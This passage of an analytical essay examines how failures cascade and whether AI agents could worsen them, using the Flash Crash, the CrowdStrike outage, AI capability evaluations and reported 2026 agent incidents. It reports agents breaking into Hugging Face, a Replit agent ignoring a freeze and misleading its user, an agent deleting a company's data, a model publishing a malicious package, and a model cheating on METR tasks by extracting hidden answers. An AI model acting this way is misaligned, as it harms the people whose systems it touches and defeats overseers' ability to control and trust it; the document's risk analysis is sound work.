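Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R others, these cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the total is 2, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. Once R reaches 1 the sum has no finite limit, and a cascade may continue until it runs out of parts to break or somebody stops it.

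Small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the expected total from 2 to about 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. Adding a few connections to a system may therefore have no noticeable effect, or it may make the system's worst failures twice as large.

Cascades also vary widely in length around the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, about 41% of cascades at R = 0.9 end with the first failure. A minority of long cascades raises the average to 10. A record of small, harmless faults is therefore weak evidence that a large failure cannot happen.

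The total also depends on how many parts fail at the start. If N parts fail at once and R is below 1, the expected total is N/(1 − R), which is very large when N is, even if R is small. The time between rounds of failures matters too, because it determines how long people have to intervene. At R = 2, a single failure grows to a total of 2,047 after ten further rounds, which takes ten days if each round lasts a day and ten seconds if each lasts a second.

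In real systems, R rises when backups run out and falls when a safety device trips or an operator disconnects something. Two well-documented failures show this, though neither involved general-purpose AI.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account in a joint report in September 2010. On a day when investors were already nervous, an investment firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

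Tying the program's selling to trading volume created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the program responded by selling faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

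At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, some buyers returned, and the price stabilised and then began to recover. The pause gave people little time to react, but it helped because it interrupted the loop, which had been running continuously.

The trouble had already reached individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too sharply, and as each firm withdrew to protect itself, fewer buyers remained, which made the problem worse. The only prices left for some orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, so a few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before. By about 3 p.m. most shares were back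 near their earlier prices. The regulators soon introduced pauses for individual shares that applied to everyone, like the pause that had steadied another market.

Some details remain in dispute. The exchange's owner objected to how much weight the report gave to a single seller. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing false orders that had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Perrow would expect the crash to have more than one cause, and none of these causes changes the account of how selling led to more selling.

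### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that looks for signs of an intruder on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine update to help the software recognise new threats. According to the company's analysis, the update relied on 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing input, and because it ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

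Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the effects were larger than that share suggests. Delta Air Lines' systems for assigning crews fell behind, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to go to them one by one and delete the faulty file. The repairs took days, although the failure had spread automatically in minutes.

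The outage grew differently from the Flash Crash. One crashed computer did not make the next one crash, so R between computers was close to zero. The damage was large because N, the number that failed at the start, was large. Those computers all relied on the same supplier and received the same file at nearly the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release such updates in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first.

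As the year 2000 approached, people feared that old software would misread the date. Many small systems did fail, but separately, and Perrow drew the reassuring conclusion that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. In 2024 the systems were no more closely connected to each other in that sense, but they shared a component that a map of the connections between airlines, hospitals and banks would not have shown.

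### What AI adds

General-purpose AI could make cascades worse by shortening the time between rounds, by causing more failures at once or by raising R.

An AI agent adds speed where a person used to be the slow step, such as approving a purchase or changing a database. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left the founder no chance to object. Handing such steps to an agent can couple a system more tightly even if nobody adds a new connection, because the person's delay was part of its slack. Agents built on language models don't make markets faster, because trading programs already outpaced people in 2010 and act in less time than a language model needs to write a reply.

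AI can also make a system harder to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy point to adaptive controllers, an older kind of automatic control that adjusts itself as it runs. These could work steadily for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate, because the steady period provided too little information to keep their settings accurate. Williams and Yampolskiy add that misleading information about a fault can be worse than none, as when two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island disagreed. Replit's agent gave its user misleading information when it wrongly told him that he could not restore his data.

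*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company, or with a similar design, tended to share more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A hospital that checks one leading model's answers with another therefore gets less protection than it would if the models' errors were independent.

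These were mostly test questions, and sharing wrong answers on a test won't necessarily lead to shared accidents in use. Two hospitals using the same model will give it different patients' data, and their staff will catch different mistakes. A closer parallel to CrowdStrike would be a provider updating a model that thousands of firms use and introducing a fault that appears in all their work on the same day. Releasing the update in stages would help there too, provided somebody can recognise the fault, but a slightly worse ranking of patients is much harder to notice than a crashed computer.

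The 2026 incidents offer two small examples for agents that react to each other. Each discovery that OpenAI's agents posted on their message board could help every agent that read it, which can raise R. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, but only one of them gave the model any further access. The problem therefore grew from one package to 15 systems and then shrank to one, partly by luck, because the run happened to time out at that point.

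Nobody can calculate a general value of R from two incidents, because it would depend on what the agents could reach, whether they shared information and how quickly the owners of other systems reacted. The claim that AI will push essential services past the point where R reaches 1 is therefore a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism but no measurements to support it.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a normal accident?

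*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies Perrow's term to the attack on Hugging Face and compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a Cornell graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread far faster than he intended, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know each other improvised a defence. The incident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, but a working international network of such teams took more than fifteen years to build.

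The essay concludes that society should expect accidents like the one at Hugging Face, and even welcome those whose causes can be studied, as a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks. Perrow, by contrast, used the idea of inevitable accidents to argue for redesigning or giving up dangerous systems. The essay acknowledges this difference but argues that a society may prefer an accident to rebuilding a technology from the ground up. That is reasonable for accidents as mild as this one, but it assumes that mild accidents will come before severe ones.

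Some of the facts fit Perrow's account well. OpenAI's staff did not foresee that agents would communicate through a service for fetching software packages. Several minor problems, including impossible tasks and unknown flaws in the service, combined into a problem much worse than any of them alone.

However, the label probably doesn't fit Perrow's own definition. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) reserves it for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because managers there had ignored warnings or broken rules, so complexity and coupling contributed to the disasters but did not cause them. OpenAI also had a warning, but staff let the test continue after the June alert. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) describes the episode as "Human failures all around." The attack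 also developed over days, which is slow for a tightly coupled system.

Perrow's work also gives a reason to doubt that verdict. Investigators look for mistakes after an accident and nearly always find some, but they seldom examine similar plants where people made the same mistakes and nothing happened. He describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident and called an accident waiting to happen shortly after it. The June alert looks damning now, but we can't judge how damning it is because AI laboratories have not published how many such alerts they receive or how many turn out to be harmless.

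The more serious objection to the fear is that the damage stayed limited, even though the agents had reached a company whose files developers worldwide download. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents kept running on OpenAI's own computers and did not copy themselves elsewhere. So OpenAI could end the attack by stopping its own test.

The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, but Perrow, who studied chemical accidents, noted that hundreds of plants with the same potential had operated for decades without another disaster on that scale. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly but were not, because the wind blew the other way, few people lived nearby, or some other condition was missing. A disaster needs many things to go wrong together, which is a reason to think disasters from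 AI agents will be rare, but also a reason not to take one mild accident as proof of safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the breach hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

In the Hugging Face attack, the missing condition was a way for the failure to spread. If the agents had altered a popular model or dataset, everyone who downloaded it could have received the change, much as CrowdStrike's customers received the faulty file. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had done this. The attack shows that agents can reach a place from which a failure could spread widely, but it is not an example of one spreading.

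### Looking for the route before an accident

Engineers who accept that a system's design determines its risk try to find in advance how a small error could become a large failure. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these engineers' methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to AI. Leveson developed the method for industries such as aviation. It treats safety as a matter of control, in which someone or something keeps a process within safe limits, using feedback about its state. Control is lost when the process leaves those limits, even if every component has worked as intended.

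For the invented hospital that ranks emergency patients with a chatbot, the analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. Name the loss to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazard that could lead to it, such as an urgent case waiting unseen.
2. Draw the control structure. The nurse can overrule the chatbot but sees only the ranking and not the patients far down the list.
3. Look for unsafe actions, such as approving the ranking without checking it, or correcting it too late.
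4. Work out how each could come about. The nurse may be too busy, the chatbot may have misread an abbreviation, or a patient may have got worse since the last entry.

Nothing in this list requires the chatbot to break down or pursue a goal of its own. The list also points to cheap remedies, such as having a nurse look at everyone who has waited more than half an hour, whatever their rank. In the cascade model, this check lowers R even if the chatbot doesn't improve.

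The method finds ways for control to fail but does not estimate how likely they are. Barrett and colleagues also limit their analysis to systems with one controller and one process. They have not yet fully covered systems with no single controller or systems with several AI agents, like the one in OpenAI's July test.

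## How far present models' limits answer the fear

A cascade needs a first failure, and many sceptics doubt that present AI models could cause one worth fearing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Doing serious harm in an unfamiliar complex system takes long, reliable and adaptive work.
2. Present models cannot do such work.
3. So the fear is premature.

The evidence on the second premise is plentiful but mixed. The first premise is weaker, and sceptics defend it much less often.

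### The sceptics' case

In a March 2026 Patent Docs article, Michael Borella argues that a language model can't distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones because it generates likely text and does not look up verified facts. He sees no credible way to fix this. He imagines an AI system that manages the construction of a nuclear power plant and gets 2% of its decisions wrong, which would be 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. He expects people to stay in charge of fields such as air traffic control and surgical robotics because they have almost no tolerance for error. He also thinks making models larger is bringing diminishing returns.

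In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts of AI progress with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI agents. The agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy. Naam is disputing forecasts of imminent superintelligence, not the fear about grids and hospitals, but his figures are the best current support for the second premise.

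OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, reports rapid improvement by the company's own estimates. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

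### How a time horizon works

Much of the dispute concerns METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A 16-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

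The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If b is small, the agent sometimes completes very long tasks but also fails at fairly short ones.

METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the underlying figures as about 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. Those two values imply that b is about 0.8, and the last two rows of the table come from the same curve with that value of b.

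| Chance of success | Task length for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | About 1.1 hours |
| 99% | About 3.5 minutes |

The 99% row is only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the curve probably has the wrong shape in the range where the 99% row falls. Even so, the table shows how a model that can often do two days' work may be unfit for a job in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

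METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be. Naam notes that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Part of his 33-fold gap therefore comes from a difference in who was timed.

### Why the longest readings are unreliable

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In January METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer and only five take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. The plausible range for Mythos Preview's horizon is therefore wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours. With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

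Cheating adds a larger uncertainty. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

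METR published newer results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised. Trial-and-error training is much harder to apply where no program can check the answer, as in choosing a research direction.

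Horizons also differ greatly between fields. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, Mythos Preview's 17.4-hour horizon would be between 10 and 26 minutes on such tasks.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's tests bear more directly on the fear, because they measure whether a model can carry out a long break-in by itself. One of them uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18.

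AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are a small sample, and two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes roughly one time in four. But the newer version also completed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the older one had not done.

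Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Power plants and factories use such systems, according to The Decoder. The April version of the model failed the simulated attack, but AISI warned against reading much into that failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the simulation, not on the industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

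On AISI's separate hacking tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, which would take an expert eight to 12 hours.

Both simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. They are small, nobody defends them, the attacker starts with access, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some evidence on that question because the company was monitoring its servers, but the attack took hundreds of agents and the monitoring caught them. Neither the simulations nor the break-in shows what would happen in a real plant, where engineers may be able to disconnect a controller and run the equipment by hand.

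The simulations may also understate what the models can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and expects a higher limit would have produced better results.

### Ordinary computer work

Models do worse at long office tasks than at attacking undefended networks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that agents carry out in ordinary desktop applications and on imitation websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

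In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts, tracing the order through e-mail and a bank account, and recovering missing employee details from an earlier report. Partway through, a new e-mail changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to notice it and ask the user, played by a program that answers.

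The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the benchmark's earlier version, where tasks typically take a person about two minutes. The agents handled individual actions well but had trouble keeping track of the whole task. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

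Those results date from June 2026, and newer models have come out since. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of the six lead its index of general capability. The tasks came from only one employer, but other users have noticed something similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted.

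Feedback is a likely reason for the contrast with AISI's results. An agent attacking a network soon learns whether a password works, while an agent filing an expense claim may get no sign that it has claimed the wrong amount. If feedback is the reason, models' limits protect a system better when harming it requires understanding how an organisation works than when it requires only breaking in.

### Two calculations about reliability

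Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of completing a 1,000-step task is about 0.004%. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that its best agent completed 20.6% of tasks that took roughly 300 steps each, which is what a success rate of about 99.5% per step would produce.

People who take the fear seriously can use the same arithmetic. Suppose a single run has only a 1% chance of succeeding at something dangerous. The chance that 1,000 independent runs all fail is again about 0.004% (0.99^1000), so at least one success is almost certain. About 300 runs give a 95% chance. That many runs is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test.

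Both calculations assume independence, which is not safe to assume. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Separate runs often fail for the same reason. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

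If the 1% success rate comes from one target in a hundred that the agent can always break into, then 1,000 runs against a single target still have only a 1% chance of success. The same runs spread over 1,000 different targets would succeed about ten times. Many weak attempts are therefore a greater danger to poorly protected systems in general than to any particular power company.

Failed attempts can also expose the agent. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the agent. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, it succeeds only about 9% of the time. Good monitoring can therefore compensate for many weaknesses, which is one reason to be careful with results from unmonitored networks.

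### Harm that needs no skill

An AI agent can cause harm without working reliably or for long, contrary to the sceptics' first premise. The coding agent at PocketOS erased the company's data with one command. If, hypothetically, each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing lasting damage, a 300-step task would have a 26% chance of doing so. A less reliable agent or a longer task would raise that risk.

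The weaknesses that kept agents from completing *OSWorld 2.0* only lowered their scores on its imitation websites, but they could be harmful in a real office. An agent that forgets a spending limit can overspend, and one that guesses which of two suppliers to pay can send the money to the wrong one.

Borella's nuclear example also depends on the harm that error-prone models can do. He writes that AI will not run critical systems unless people are prepared for reactor meltdowns and planes falling out of the sky. This is a prediction about people, that they will not put such error-prone models in charge of anything critical. Most reactor operators may well be that careful, but not everyone is, since government agencies report that AI agents already support critical work.

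Sandboxx's *Why today's military AI isn't capable of 'going rogue'* (2023) makes a similar concession, accepting that armed AI systems could kill in ways their operators did not intend. It likens a drone that destroys a friendly missile site to a robot arm that is meant to pick out red marbles but also takes some blue ones. The article argues that both have made an error and neither has turned against anyone. That is a fair answer to the fear of malicious machines, but it does not make such errors less dangerous.

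Incompetence limits some kinds of harm. An agent that loses track of its task is less likely to keep up an attack for weeks, adapt when defenders respond or hide what it has done, so its accidents should stay small unless the surrounding system magnifies them. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest against the fear of permanent, catastrophic loss of control. METR partly agrees. In its June evaluation, it judged that current models' limited capability did more than their alignment to limit the risk of catastrophic loss of control, but it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. OpenAI had the right to review that evaluation before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

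### What the results show about deployed models

Several of these results come from models that customers could not use at the time, or from tests in which the models were told to do things a deployed product should refuse.

| Result | What the testers ran | What it shows about deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon of 16 hours or more | An early version of Mythos Preview | Little directly, since the best public models then scored lower |
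| AISI's simulated attacks | Two versions of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 | What a model might do for an attacker who got past its safeguards |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Released models, on imitation websites | How well they handled long office tasks in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Agents that OpenAI's own staff use | How reliable agents are in one expert workplace |
| Hong's work tasks | Six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra | That even leading models fall short of one employer's standard |

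Results for Mythos Preview need particular care because two versions share the name. According to Epoch AI, the early version came from an internal checkpoint (a saved stage of training), and participants in Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme, received a much stronger version in April. Some people concluded from the early version's results that the model was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking.

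AI companies' internal models can also be ahead of their public ones. For February and March 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the best public models and judged that the best internal ones probably reached 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 1.5 hours for public models and three to four hours for internal ones. A limit found in a public model is therefore weak evidence about accidents inside an AI company, such as the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an unreleased model.

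The evidence on deployed models supports much of the second premise. These models are often unreliable at long and messy work, and their safeguards are meant to block the kind of attack that AISI tested. The evidence supports the conclusion much less well, because companies also connect these models to their databases and payment systems.

### Claims of incapacity that have and have not lasted

Sandboxx's article quoted the Congressional Research Service, which had reported that AI systems were still "constrained to narrowly-defined tasks". That description no longer fits a general-purpose agent that can write software, attack a network and complete half of an expense claim. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Models' failure on the industrial simulation ended after about a month. Borella's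 claim of diminishing returns fits poorly with OpenAI's figures. They show agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in the seven months after he wrote, though OpenAI was measuring its own agents.

The claim that models cannot be trusted with long, messy work has held up better, as has the claim that their judgement is poor where no program can check the result. Physical work also remains difficult. Borella notes that describing how to fix a leaking pipe is far easier than building a robot that can do it. METR put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee. The difficulty with physical work offers less protection than it might seem to, because computers already control much of the equipment in a power grid and nearly all trading in a modern market.

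Calling the fear premature is a claim about timing, so the pace of improvement matters as well as the present level. METR's horizons have been doubling about every four months. AISI estimated in February that horizons for hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Naam notes that exponential growth closes even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His 33-fold gap would take about five, or 20 months at METR's rate. He responds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do reliably in real work grew far more slowly than that between June and October. Four months of figures from one company are too little to show which pace will continue.

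## What AI systems still need from people

Another reply to the fear is that AI systems depend on people, who can withhold what the systems need. OpenAI did this when it ended the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its own test. People who give this reply expect that AI systems will always depend on something people can stop.

### An argument from the 1840s

The reply goes back to Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who published notes in the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." But she also saw that people could specify the steps of a calculation without knowing its result, so the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out.

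A century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing took up her remark in a paper on whether machines can think. Turing (1950) considered the claim that a machine can never surprise people, and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behaviour carelessly. He thought the claim rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict new ones. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. That description fits today's trained models better than Lovelace's remark does.

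Turing could be surprised by his program and still switch the computer off, so surprise alone does not mean a loss of control. Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how surprise could lead to a loss of control in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He attacked the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. He thought it did not follow from this saying, as many people assumed, that they could interfere with a machine at any time. He pointed to IBM's draughts program, which learned from its games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

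Wiener's main argument was that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing in time to stop it before it does damage. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he wrote. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the body gives no information about its position. The same problem can arise with slower machines. The owner of an automated bottle factory could go bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

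Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied to Wiener in Science that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, except when it occasionally malfunctions, its apparent intentions are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by specified rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents Samuel as one of the people in the industry who pushed back against Wiener. His employer sold computers and had a reason to reassure the public, though that does not make his argument wrong.

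Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions, so both can be right about the same event. Samuel explained where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener asked whether people can correct the machine in time. OpenAI's staff gave their agents the goal of passing a test. Breaking into Hugging Face was a subsidiary intention in roughly Samuel's sense, although no programmer had written a rule that led to it. The attack could be traced back to a human instruction, but that did not make Hugging Face any safer.

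Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and said computers had contributed greatly to progress. He also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, when he thought computers would always be too limited to be dangerous, and had wrongly believed that they could not process information. The record up to 1981 favoured Samuel, but most computers then followed rules that people had written, and Wiener's warning was mainly about machines that learn.

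### When people supply each input

AI systems depend on people for at least five things: goals and instructions, training data and feedback, help during a task, permissions and passwords, and computers with their power and upkeep. Supplying something a system needs does not always give people control over it. For example, withdrawing instructions partway through a task may not stop a system, while cutting power to its computers would.

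| Input | When people supply it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and instructions | Mostly at the start | The user, if the agent follows the new instruction |
| Training data and feedback | Before release | Nobody, once training is over |
| Help during a task | While the task continues | Whoever is helping |
| Permissions and passwords | At the start, or for each action | The owner of each account or system |
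| Computers, power and upkeep | Continuously | Whoever runs the machines |

### Goals and instructions

Today's agents start work when a person or another program gives them a task. In a September 2026 report on its own research, OpenAI writes that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a very small share of what its agents wrote. The company hopes to reduce this dependence on people and wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

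Even when people set the overall goal, the agent decides how to divide it into smaller ones. Agents can also start other agents, called "subagents", which may be working from instructions that no person has read. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts the agents its researchers run. Wiener compared the general difficulty to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, but Wiener thought the two did not go together. An assistant who asks about every step saves nobody any work, so people give agents some freedom to choose their steps.

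To withdraw a goal, someone has to send the agent a new instruction. A company that relies on instructions to stop an agent therefore depends on the agent to read and follow them, which Replit's agent did not do when its user declared a freeze.

### Training data and feedback

To build a model, developers need huge amounts of text, much of it written by people, and a way to grade the model's attempts at tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the finished model runs from these without more training data. People can therefore influence a model a great deal through training, but only in advance. They can refuse to train a model further, as OpenAI did with one in September 2026, but withholding new data will not remove anything unwanted that the model has already learned.

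Feedback also conveys less about what people want than one might expect. Turing observed that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit, so 10,000 marked attempts carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much information as half a page of plain text. This limits how precisely marks alone can convey which ways of passing are acceptable, which leaves room for reward hacking. It does not limit what models know, because they learn most of that from text.

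Wiener described a military version of the problem. The makers of a machine for directing nuclear war could not train it on real examples, so they would have to use a war game. If the game's scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose actions that counted as a victory in the game but destroyed the country.

AI systems now help build their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The figure is Anthropic's assessment of its own research, based on ratings produced by its own models.

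Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a narrower but clearer measure, a benchmark called CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. People had already chosen the research questions, collected the data and written the code, so the scores show that models need less help to repeat research, but not that they can direct it.

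### Help during a task

OpenAI's September report has the most direct figures on how often agents need help. The agents worked for OpenAI's own researchers. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

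This is good evidence that agents doing long tasks still relied heavily on people in mid-2026. It does not show that more than half of the tasks would have failed without help, because an intervention may be a rescue, a small correction or a change of mind by the researcher. Some of the successful tasks, though fewer than half, had no intervention. The figure also covers only success at the assigned task, and an agent that needs help with its task may still be able to do damage, such as deleting a database, without help.

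The researchers also have limited time to watch the agents. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Even if the staff had spent all their time watching agents, they would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

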